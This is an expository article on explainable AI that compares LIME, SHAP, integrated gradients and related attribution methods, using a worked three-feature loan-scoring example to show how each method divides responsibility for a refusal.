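# Explaining black-box AI decisions and what counts as a sufficient explanation

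## Black-box models, explanations after the fact, and who asks for them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to account for the outputs of AI models in terms people can understand. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, trace it to the expert systems of early AI research. Most current work, however, concerns machine learning, in which a program learns from many examples how to turn inputs into outputs. A bank can train a model on past borrowers' records and use it to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. Doctors use such models to support diagnosis, and judges in some countries consult them when setting bail.

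Many AI systems that make decisions are black-box models, meaning that people cannot follow the path from input to output because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Researchers and companies mostly use separate techniques, applied after training, to explain what such a model did. People still disagree about how good these explanations are, and for whom.

### Why the makers cannot read their own models

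A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs are close enough to the desired ones. As the philosopher Carlos Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but they do not normally choose the final weights, so they understand how the model was made better than they understand the model itself. The companies that build the largest models acknowledge this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies its models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

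Developers can look up any weight in a model, but they cannot interpret weights one at a time, because the effect of each depends on the values of many others. Single neurons do not correspond neatly to the meaningful units of the computation either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes internally, describes neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no connection a person would recognise. Someone who finds such a neuron active cannot tell from that alone which concept activated it. Sheh and Monteath argue that a printout of every weight and intermediate value would be, in a sense, a complete explanation, but would be useless for any problem of interest.

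Researchers have made some progress on very small cases. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, which left each neuron with only a few dozen connections. In one model, the researchers isolated the few parts that choose the right closing quotation mark in a line of code. Those parts still did the job after the researchers removed the rest of the model, but failed when a few of the connections were deleted. The models were far smaller than leading systems, however, and large parts of them remained unexplained.

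A system can also be opaque because it is kept secret. A lender might score applicants with a short points table and refuse to show it to anyone. Zednik borrows a definition from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, that covers this case as well, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for explaining what it does. Opacity is therefore always relative to someone, and the lender's table is opaque only to those who haven't seen it. Publishing the table would solve the problem, but publishing the weights of a large neural network would end the secrecy and still leave the network opaque.

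### A loan model small enough to check

The techniques are easier to judge on a model whose workings are known. Suppose a lender records three yes/no features of each applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: J, a short time in the current job; M, a missed payment in the past; and D, high debt. The model computes

Score = 80 − 10J − 20M − 30·M·D

and the lender approves anyone who scores 55 or more. Three features allow eight kinds of applicant.

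| Features present | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Approve |
| J | 70 | Approve |
| M | 60 | Approve |
| D | 80 | Approve |
| J and M | 50 | Refuse |
| J and D | 70 | Approve |
| M and D | 30 | Refuse |
| J, M and D | 20 | Refuse |

The applicant to be explained has all three features. She scores 20, and the lender refuses her.

Because of the formula's last term, high debt lowers the score only when the applicant has also missed a payment. An applicant with D alone scores 80, the same as one with no marks against her, but with a missed payment, high debt takes away 30 points. Those points belong to debt and the missed payment jointly, so any method that gives debt a single number needs a rule for how many of them to attribute to debt.

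The formula is readable only so that the methods can be checked against it. A real black-box model would have many more inputs and no formula a person could understand, so the techniques have to work without access to this formula too.

### Explaining a finished model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. It is local if it covers one output, such as a lender's refusal of one applicant, and global if it covers the model's general behaviour, such as how the lender's model treats missed payments. Related terms are less settled. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers treat "interpretability" as a precondition of "explainability", some reverse the order, and others use the two words interchangeably.

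The basic difficulty with explaining a model from outside is that too many explanations fit. Sheh and Monteath compare it to drawing a curve through a single data point, since infinitely many curves pass through that point and only one of the possible explanations matches the process that produced the decision. In the loan model, "the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment" and "the lender refuses anyone with at least two marks against them" both fit the applicant's case, so nobody who saw only this refusal could choose between them. Each rule is right about seven of the eight kinds of applicant. The first is wrong about applicants with M alone, and the second is wrong about those with J and D together.

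Explanations can therefore be judged by two standards, which researchers have often conflated. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The applicant might well be convinced if she were told that she was refused for her short time in the job. Yet without that mark she would have scored 30, and the lender would still have refused her. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation will take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

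People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation reflects how a model works, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

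Definitions of faithfulness also differ in what an explanation must match. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a given input, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process. If a lender replaced the formula above with a stored list of the eight scores, the computation would be quite different, but no applicant or outside tester could detect the change from the outputs. An explanation could therefore correctly describe what the model does and still be wrong about how it does it. The behaviour may be all that matters to a credit applicant, but an engineer who wants to predict how the model will handle unfamiliar inputs has reason to want the computation explained too.

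### Models that need no separate explanation

Some models are simple enough to read directly. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, can reproduce all eight of the lender's decisions. It asks whether there is a missed payment, and approves if there is none. If there is one, it asks about a short time in the job, and refuses if the answer is yes; if the answer is no, it asks about debt and refuses only when debt is high. The route that an applicant takes through the tree is the explanation, and it is faithful because it is also the computation. (The applicant with all three marks leaves the tree after two questions, so her debt never comes up.)

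The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using models of this sort instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Many researchers read those weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered, until later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

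### What a method needs to see

Post-hoc methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. LIME and SHAP, two widely used techniques, can work with inputs and outputs alone. They change the input, observe the output, and calculate an attribution, a number for each feature that measures how much it contributed. Other methods can search in the same way for counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would have altered the decision. Eight queries are enough to learn the full behaviour of a model with three yes/no features, but thirty such features have more than a billion combinations, so practical methods have to sample and estimate.

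Other methods require access to the model's internals. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input by working backwards through the network, which requires its weights. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's intermediate values to find out whether some piece of information is present there. Mechanistic methods alter those intermediate values to see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues regard this last kind of evidence as the strongest available, but also as resource-intensive and often incomplete. They also note that although gradient methods use the network's internals, they show only which inputs mattered, not how the network used them.

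Access therefore depends on who is asking. The lender's engineers may be able to use every method described here. An outside researcher may only be allowed to submit test cases, and an applicant usually has only the decision in her own case and whatever the lender chooses or is required to tell her.

### Five people, one refusal

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without naming who has to interpret it. They distinguished six roles and worked through a loan application as one example. A slightly simpler list of stakeholders (anyone who builds, uses, checks or is affected by a model) is enough here.

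| Stakeholder | In the loan case | A question about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The engineers who trained the model | Did the model pick up a real pattern here, or an error in our data? |
| Deployer | The lender | Does this refusal follow our credit policy, and can we defend it? |
| Expert user | The loan officer | Should I accept this score or overrule it? |
| Affected person | The applicant | Why did you refuse me, and what would get me the loan? |
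| Auditor or regulator | A financial supervisor | Does the model treat people like her lawfully? |

Tomsett and colleagues also include the past borrowers whose records the lender used to train the model. These borrowers may want to know how their data affect decisions about strangers, and may not be aware that the lender used their data.

One explanation will rarely answer all five questions. The applicant needs a local one, while the supervisor needs something closer to a global one, because a single refusal can hardly show a pattern of discrimination. The formality a supervisor expects can also conflict with the simplicity that ordinary users look for, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), researchers designed many of the techniques mainly to help developers and other researchers inspect models, so it is unclear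 how well they serve anyone else. Smith, Chopra and colleagues found in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) that builders of generative AI are still much more likely than its end-users to feel that current transparency practices meet their needs.

Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear applicants will game the model if they understand it too well. In the example, someone with a missed payment, high debt and a steady job scores 30. If he knew the formula, he could move his debt where the lender couldn't see it for a month, score 60 and get the loan, though he would be no more likely to repay it. Lenders have other motives for secrecy, but this one has some merit, and it conflicts directly with the applicant's wish to know what to change.

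### Sufficient reasons and sufficient explanations

In formal logic, a sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives this definition and proves that every decision has at least one such reason. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), the same idea was previously called a "PI-explanation". A missed payment together with high debt is a sufficient reason for the applicant's refusal. Anyone with both of these marks gets a score of 30 or 20, depending on time in the job, and is refused either way, but neither mark alone guarantees refusal. The missed payment together with the short time in the job is another sufficient reason. A rejected university applicant in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) also has two, one that includes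 a low test score and one that does not mention the test.

People who evaluate explanations use "sufficiency" in another sense. In a measure that Shanklin and colleagues describe, the evaluator gives the model only the words the explanation marks as important and records how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. An explanation scores better when the fall is smaller.

A sufficient explanation, by contrast, gives its recipient what their purpose or legal right requires. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant that her missed payment and high debt were together enough to refuse her. She pays off the debt and applies again. Her score is now 50, five points short, because the missed payment and her short time in the job are also enough for a refusal. The lender's explanation could have been sufficient for an auditor who wanted only to confirm that the first refusal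 followed from the scoring rules, but it was not sufficient for the applicant, who wanted to know how to get the loan.

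## Local surrogates and Shapley values (LIME and SHAP)

LIME and SHAP both describe a model's output as a starting value plus an attribution for each feature. They use different rules to divide the 30 points that high debt and the missed payment jointly subtract, and each rule has settings that someone must choose.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. The procedure that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed has four steps:

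1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, each either present or absent.
2. Make many variants by removing random parts, and query the model on each.
3. Weight each variant by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

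Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black-box model and x is the case. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, and L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For a linear surrogate, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the variants z:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A narrow kernel gives distant variants almost no weight, while a wide one weights them almost as much as near ones. Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to allow at most K features. They select these with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, then fit the coefficients by least squares.

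Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" in one message. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers. This would not have been obvious from the accuracy figure or the raw messages. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it.

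### The surrogate for the refused applicant

The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so we don't need to sample them. Suppose a variant's weight is divided by three for each feature that differs from the applicant's. The applicant then has weight 1, variants with one change have 1/3, those with two have 1/9, and the variant with no marks, which differs in all three features, has 1/27. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME's default weights for tabular data have this form.

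The weights make the fit easy to do by hand. For any one mark, the variants that have it carry three times the weight of those that lack it, or three-quarters of the total, whatever the other marks are. A missed payment costs 20 points when debt is low and 50 when it is high, and debt is high in three-quarters of the weighted variants, so its coefficient is −(20 + ¾ × 30) = −42.5. High debt costs 30 points with a missed payment and nothing without one, so its coefficient is −¾ × 30 = −22.5. The short time in the job always costs 10. The surrogate is

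Surrogate score = 96.875 − 10J − 42.5M − 22.5D

Each coefficient is the average effect of a mark among applicants similar to this one. The coefficients add up to −75, but she scored only 60 points less than someone with no marks, so they do not divide up the points she lost. The surrogate gives her 21.875, while her actual score is 20. It is further off for people less like her. It gives an applicant with only a missed payment 54.375, just under the threshold of 55, and so would refuse someone the lender approves. If the lender had limited the explanation to two features, LIME would have dropped her short time in the job, even though that and the missed payment are together enough for a refusal.

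The choice of a third was arbitrary, and the figures depend on it.

| Weight kept per changed feature | J | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (very narrow kernel) | −10 | −50 | −30 |
| 1/3 | −10 | −42.5 | −22.5 |
| About 0.8 (default width for three features) | −10 | −36.7 | −16.7 |
| 1 (infinitely wide kernel) | −10 | −35 | −15 |

The first row shows what the applicant would gain by removing each mark on its own. No row is the correct one, because "near the applicant" has no natural meaning when every feature is a yes or a no. On real data, changing the kernel width can even reverse a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a model on a wine dataset and found that a feature could count for a prediction at one width and against it at a larger one. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. However, according to *OptiLIME* (2020), a wider kernel makes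 explanations more stable from one run to the next but less close to the model.

Another setting is the number of ranges LIME uses for numerical features. By default, it sorts each feature's values into four ranges and reports the effect of being in a range. Two applicants whose values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if their scores differ. When Garreau and von Luxburg used five ranges instead of four on a simple linear model, all the coefficients for a case in the middle of the data fell to nearly zero. They also proved some reassuring results, including that LIME gives no weight to a feature the model ignores.

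### Dividing the points by averaging over orders

SHAP relies on an older idea. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide what they earn together when some of them are worth more in combination than alone. His answer was to let the players join one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the payoff changes on joining, and average over all possible orders. If v(S) is the payoff to a group S and there are n players, player i receives

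φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the size of the group. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

In the loan example, the players are the three marks, and v(S) is the change in score when an applicant with no marks acquires those in S. The three marks can be added in six orders.

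| Order in which the marks arrive | J | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, M, D | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| J, D, M | −10 | −50 | 0 |
| M, J, D | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| M, D, J | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| D, J, M | −10 | −50 | 0 |
| D, M, J | −10 | −50 | 0 |
| Average | −10 | −35 | −15 |

The 30 joint points go to whichever of debt and the missed payment comes later in an order. Each comes later in half the orders, so each gets 15 of those points on average. The three averages add up to −60, exactly the difference between her score and that of an applicant with no marks.

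Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* why no other rule satisfies the axioms. Any game is a sum of simple games, in each of which a fixed group earns a fixed amount only if all its members are present. The loan formula is already written this way, with −10 for J, −20 for M and −30 for M and D together. The dummy axiom gives J no share of the −30, and symmetry and efficiency give M and D −15 each. Linearity then allows M's shares of −20 and −15 to be added, for a total of −35.

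The even split of the joint points therefore comes from the symmetry axiom. The split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the lender's model makes debt and the missed payment equally responsible for those points.

### Turning a prediction into a game

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), although other researchers had already applied Shapley's rule to models. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of contributions. They proved that among explanations of this kind, only Shapley values have three properties. The contributions add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the case gets a contribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present,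 its contribution does not fall (consistency). LIME with its usual weights can violate local accuracy, as the surrogate above did when it gave the applicant 21.875.

The uniqueness proof assumes the game is already defined, but someone has to define it. The model cannot score a person whose debt is blank, so computing v(S) requires a value for each absent feature. The simplest choice is to copy these values from one reference applicant. The table of orders used an applicant with no marks. Suppose the reference applicant instead has high debt and no other marks. She also scores 80, because high debt alone does not lower the score. Both she and the applicant being explained have high debt, so debt gets 0, while the missed payment lowers the score by 50 points in every order. The Shapley values become −10, −50 and 0, which again add up to −60.

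Both sets of figures are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. The first explains why she scored 60 points less than someone with no marks, and the second why she scored 60 points less than someone whose only mark is high debt. Paying off her debt would raise her score by 30 points, to 50, and she would still not get the loan. So the 0 does not mean that her debt did no harm, and the −15 is not the number of points she would gain by paying it off. A lender required to list its reasons in order of importance would put debt second if it used the first calculation and leave it out if it used the second.

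A reference point can also be a group. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, showed that the Shapley values computed against a group are the average of those computed against each member. In the table below, each kind of applicant counts equally.

| The applicant compared with | Average score | J | M | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no marks | 80 | −10 | −35 | −15 | −60 |
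| Someone with high debt only | 80 | −10 | −50 | 0 | −60 |
| The five kinds the lender approves | 72 | −6 | −34 | −12 | −52 |
| All eight kinds | 57.5 | −5 | −21.25 | −11.25 | −37.5 |

Users of SHAP often compare a case with the average over all the data, as in the last row. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that this average may not correspond to any possible case. Here the average score is 57.5, which no applicant can get. A refused applicant also seems to have little reason to want to know how she differs from a group that includes other refused applicants.

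Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for an explanation should choose the comparison deliberately. They explained one rejected application from the lending site Lending Club twice. When they compared it with all applications, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio had attributions of 0.00. When they compared it with accepted applications only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, still well below the 0.11 for recently opened accounts but enough for the three features to appear in the explanation. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) reaches the same conclusion, and describes a feature that appeared to protect an applicant from rejection only because the applicant was compared with the whole training set.

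Large effects can also cancel out when averaged. In a bicycle rental model that Merrick and Taly studied, the hour of the day had an average attribution close to zero, yet it mattered more than any other feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

The attributions also depend on which output the method explains. If it explains the lender's decision instead of the score, the payoff is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The missed payment tips the decision in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3 of the responsibility. The other two marks each tip it in one order and get 1/6. Debt counted for more than the short time in the job when the method explained the score, but the two count equally towards the decision.

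### Coping with the number of combinations

The formula requires v(S) for every group of features. With n features there are 2ⁿ groups, which is 8 for three features and about a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around twenty features. If the reference point is a group of people, each v(S) takes one query per member.

One way round this is to average over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer queries. It fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs, as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are the Shapley values. A group of size s gets the weight

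(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of groups of that size. For the empty and the full group the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the reference score and the applicant's score exactly. With three features, the other six groups all have weight 1/3, and the fit gives −10, −35 and −15. (The infinitely wide LIME kernel gave the same figures, but only because no more than two features interact in the loan formula.)

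With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a group of one or nine features 70 times the weight of a group of five. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the case, whereas KernelSHAP weights inputs near the reference point as heavily as those near the case.

For large n, KernelSHAP also has to sample, so its output is an estimate, and users may not know how rough it is. When Merrick and Taly used 100 random reference cases for their bicycle model, the 95% confidence interval for the attribution to hour of the day was −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0 to 5.1. KernelSHAP's official software warned users who supplied more than 100 reference cases.

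TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, but only for decision trees and models that add up many trees, which are common for tabular data. The path to each leaf tests only some of the features, so the algorithm doesn't have to evaluate every group of features separately. As *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains, it goes down each tree and tracks what proportion of the groups of each size would end up in each branch. It separates the groups by size because the Shapley weights depend on size. The running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced this to linear time.

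### Absent features when features are correlated

Even an exact Shapley value calculation requires a choice about what it means for a feature to be "absent". The marginal treatment takes the absent values from people in the reference group regardless of their other features, while the conditional treatment takes them only from people who share the known features. The two agree when the features are independent, which they rarely are in real records.

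Suppose half of the lender's past applicants had both a missed payment and high debt, and the other half had neither. Half of each group had been in their jobs only a short time. The average score is 50, so the attributions for the refused applicant must add to −30. J's attribution is −5 under either treatment.

The conditional treatment cannot separate the effect of debt from that of the missed payment. Learning that she has one reveals that she has the other and lowers her expected score by 25 points, after which the second adds nothing, so each gets −12.5. The marginal treatment gives everyone in the group a missed payment while leaving their debts alone. This lowers the score by 20 points for half of them and changes nothing for the rest, an average of −10. Giving everyone high debt as well lowers the average by another 15. In the opposite order, debt changes nothing and the missed payment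 lowers the average by 25. Averaged over the two orders, the missed payment gets −17.5 and debt gets −7.5, which is closer to how the formula uses them. But to calculate these values, the method had to query the model about people with a missed payment and no debt, and there had never been any. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) criticizes the marginal treatment in general for forcing a model to extrapolate to inputs for which it had little or no training data.

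Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's v(S) conditionally but assumed independent features to make the computation practical, which amounts to the marginal treatment. According to *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, this assumption is known to mislead when features depend strongly on each other. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue instead from the theory of causation that the marginal treatment is the right way to drop a feature, and that the SHAP software was therefore right despite its mistaken theoretical justification.

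In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the conditional and marginal treatments depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. The conditional treatment gave body mass index some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. The marginal treatment gave it none.

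For loans, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set them to the average one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional ranking. This result was almost inevitable, since changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot alter its output. Still, the effect on the output is what matters to someone who wants a different decision from this model. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the model used some genes from correlated groups but not others that were just as informative.

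An auditor looking for discrimination has reason to want both. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values can reveal when a model relies on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features. But they can also make direct discrimination look milder. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose model recommends every man and no women. In their data, everyone who is good at lifting is a man. For these men, conditional values divide the credit equally between sex and lifting ability, although the model does not use lifting ability.

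### Attributions misread as facts about the world

Even a faithful attribution describes only the model. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a well-known case in which a model predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma had received the quickest treatment, which is probably why more of them survived. An attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have described the model accurately, but using it as medical advice would have been dangerous.

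Researchers often mistake explanations of a model for facts about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, identified 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, for instance about which smartphone features customers prefer. They then tested such inferences on simulated data with known effects. SHAP and LIME often got even the direction of an effect wrong, although the true relationships were linear, the features were independent and the models predicted well.

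For SHAP, part of the reason is that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Someone with an exactly average income gets 0 for income, however much the model relies on it, and someone below the average gets the opposite sign from someone above. Ragodos and colleagues found that dividing by that difference helps, but they still advise using attributions only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in other ways.

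Correlated features can also make Shapley values misleading, even under the conditional treatment. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. Both diabetes and the carbohydrates in breakfast raise the glucose reading. A large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value for diabetes because it offers another explanation for a high reading, which makes the reading weaker evidence of disease. A good predictor should use this information, but it is a mistake to interpret the negative value as a beneficial effect of breakfast on health.

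Martin and Haufe correct for this by calculating what would happen if someone intervened to set the other features, rather than just observing them. Breakfast then gets no credit. Their method requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be worked out from the data alone. It also isn't designed to show which features the predictor uses, and an engineer checking the predictor would still need to know that it uses breakfast.

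### Extensions to generative models

Most recent extensions apply the same ideas to models that generate text or images. The players are parts of the prompt, and the payoff has to be a number computed from the output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) measures how similar the answer to a partial prompt is to the answer to the full prompt. The attribution therefore shows which parts of the prompt led to the full prompt's answer, whether or not that answer was good.

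Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which undermines efficiency, the property that attributions add up to the total. In the Shapley sum, each group's payoff appears with both plus and minus signs and cancels out. If the software reruns the model each time, the two payoffs differ and no longer cancel. Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing the first answer for each group and reusing it. Each stored answer is still one random draw, though, so a second run could produce different attributions. To save queries, they also tried varying only a few neighbouring parts of the prompt at a time, but this version satisfies neither efficiency nor symmetry.

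Computing Shapley values is a greater problem for language models than for credit models. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) treats the pieces of a question and of an image as players to measure how far a model answers from the wording alone. With thousands of pieces, an exact calculation is infeasible. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies single-reference Shapley values to language models that read financial texts, also lists computation as a notable limitation. TokenShapley, a method described in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), credits the words of a source text by comparing the model's internal representations of them with those of the words it generates, so it needs access to those representations, which an outside user may not have.

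Dehghani (2025) extends LIME's approach to generative models in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*. The method changes the words of a prompt, measures how far the outputs shift, and fits a weighted linear surrogate that gives each word a score. Dehghani applied the method to language models and to image editors that follow written instructions. In one test, an editor produced snowy scenes when the altered prompt still contained the word "snowing" and scenes without snow when it did not.

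Measuring a word's influence by removing it requires defining what "absent" means. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats the absent word as unknown, so that any word in the model's vocabulary could stand in its place. This avoids the broken sentence that deleting the word could create. The word's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the response with the actual word and its probability with the word unknown. However, the method tests one word at a time, so it can miss the influence of words that duplicate each other. If a prompt states the same fact twice, hiding either mention may barely change the response's probability, and both then score close to zero. A Shapley calculation would also test the prompt with both mentions hidden and divide the credit between them, but it would need many more queries.

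## Gradients, heat maps and concepts in neural networks

Unlike LIME and SHAP, gradient methods need access to a neural network's weights. They produce most of the heat maps that researchers lay over images.

### The plain gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes very slightly. An image classifier computes a score S for every class c it can recognise, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, define the sensitivity map of an image x as

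M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x

One backward pass through the network computes the slope for every pixel. Drawing the slopes in colour over the image produces a heat map, also called a saliency map.

The loan model's yes-or-no features have no slopes, so we let them take any value between 0 and 1, with D = 0.5 meaning moderately high debt. The slope is then −10 for J, −20 − 30D for M and −30M for D. For the refused applicant, whose features are all 1, the slopes are −10 for J, −50 for M and −30 for D.

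The two slopes add up to −90, but she scores only 60 points less than someone with no marks. Each slope is correct about what would happen if that mark alone changed. But she would regain all 30 joint points by removing either the missed payment or the debt, so both slopes include those points and adding the slopes counts them twice.

A slope can also be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. This saturation problem affects the refused applicant when the gradient is used to explain the decision instead of the score. She is 35 points below the threshold,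 so no tiny change would get her approved, and all three slopes are zero.

### Averaging out the noise

Gradient maps of photographs are often speckled with bright pixels that have no obvious connection to the object. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the network might depend on those pixels, but they suspected that the gradients fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. To check, they altered an image in small steps, ending with a copy that a person could not tell apart from the original. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed considerably.

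Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise)

Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with. Their results are evidence that the maps are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful to the network.

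The noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies this as a source of further noise in the maps, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises keeping every copy within range. In the loan model, about half the noisy copies would have a D above 1, the highest valid value. The averages would still be −10, −50 and −30, because the slopes change in proportion to M and D and the noise cancels out. SmoothGrad does not correct the double counting.

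### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved both the saturation and the double counting by averaging the slopes along a route instead of taking them at one point. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a reference point x′ and moves in a straight line to the case x. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the model and α is the fraction of the route covered. The integral is the average slope along the way, and the first factor is how far the feature moved.

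The reference point is someone with no marks. At fraction α of the route, J, M and D all equal α, so the slopes are −10, −20 − 30α and −30α. Since α averages ½ over the route, the attributions are −10, −35 and −15. The slope for debt is zero at the start, because there is no missed payment for it to combine with, and reaches −30 only at the end. The plain gradient uses only the slopes at the end.

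| Method | J | M | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the applicant | −10 | −50 | −30 | −90 |
| Integrated gradients, from someone with no marks | −10 | −35 | −15 | −60 |
| Integrated gradients, from someone with high debt only | −10 | −50 | 0 | −60 |

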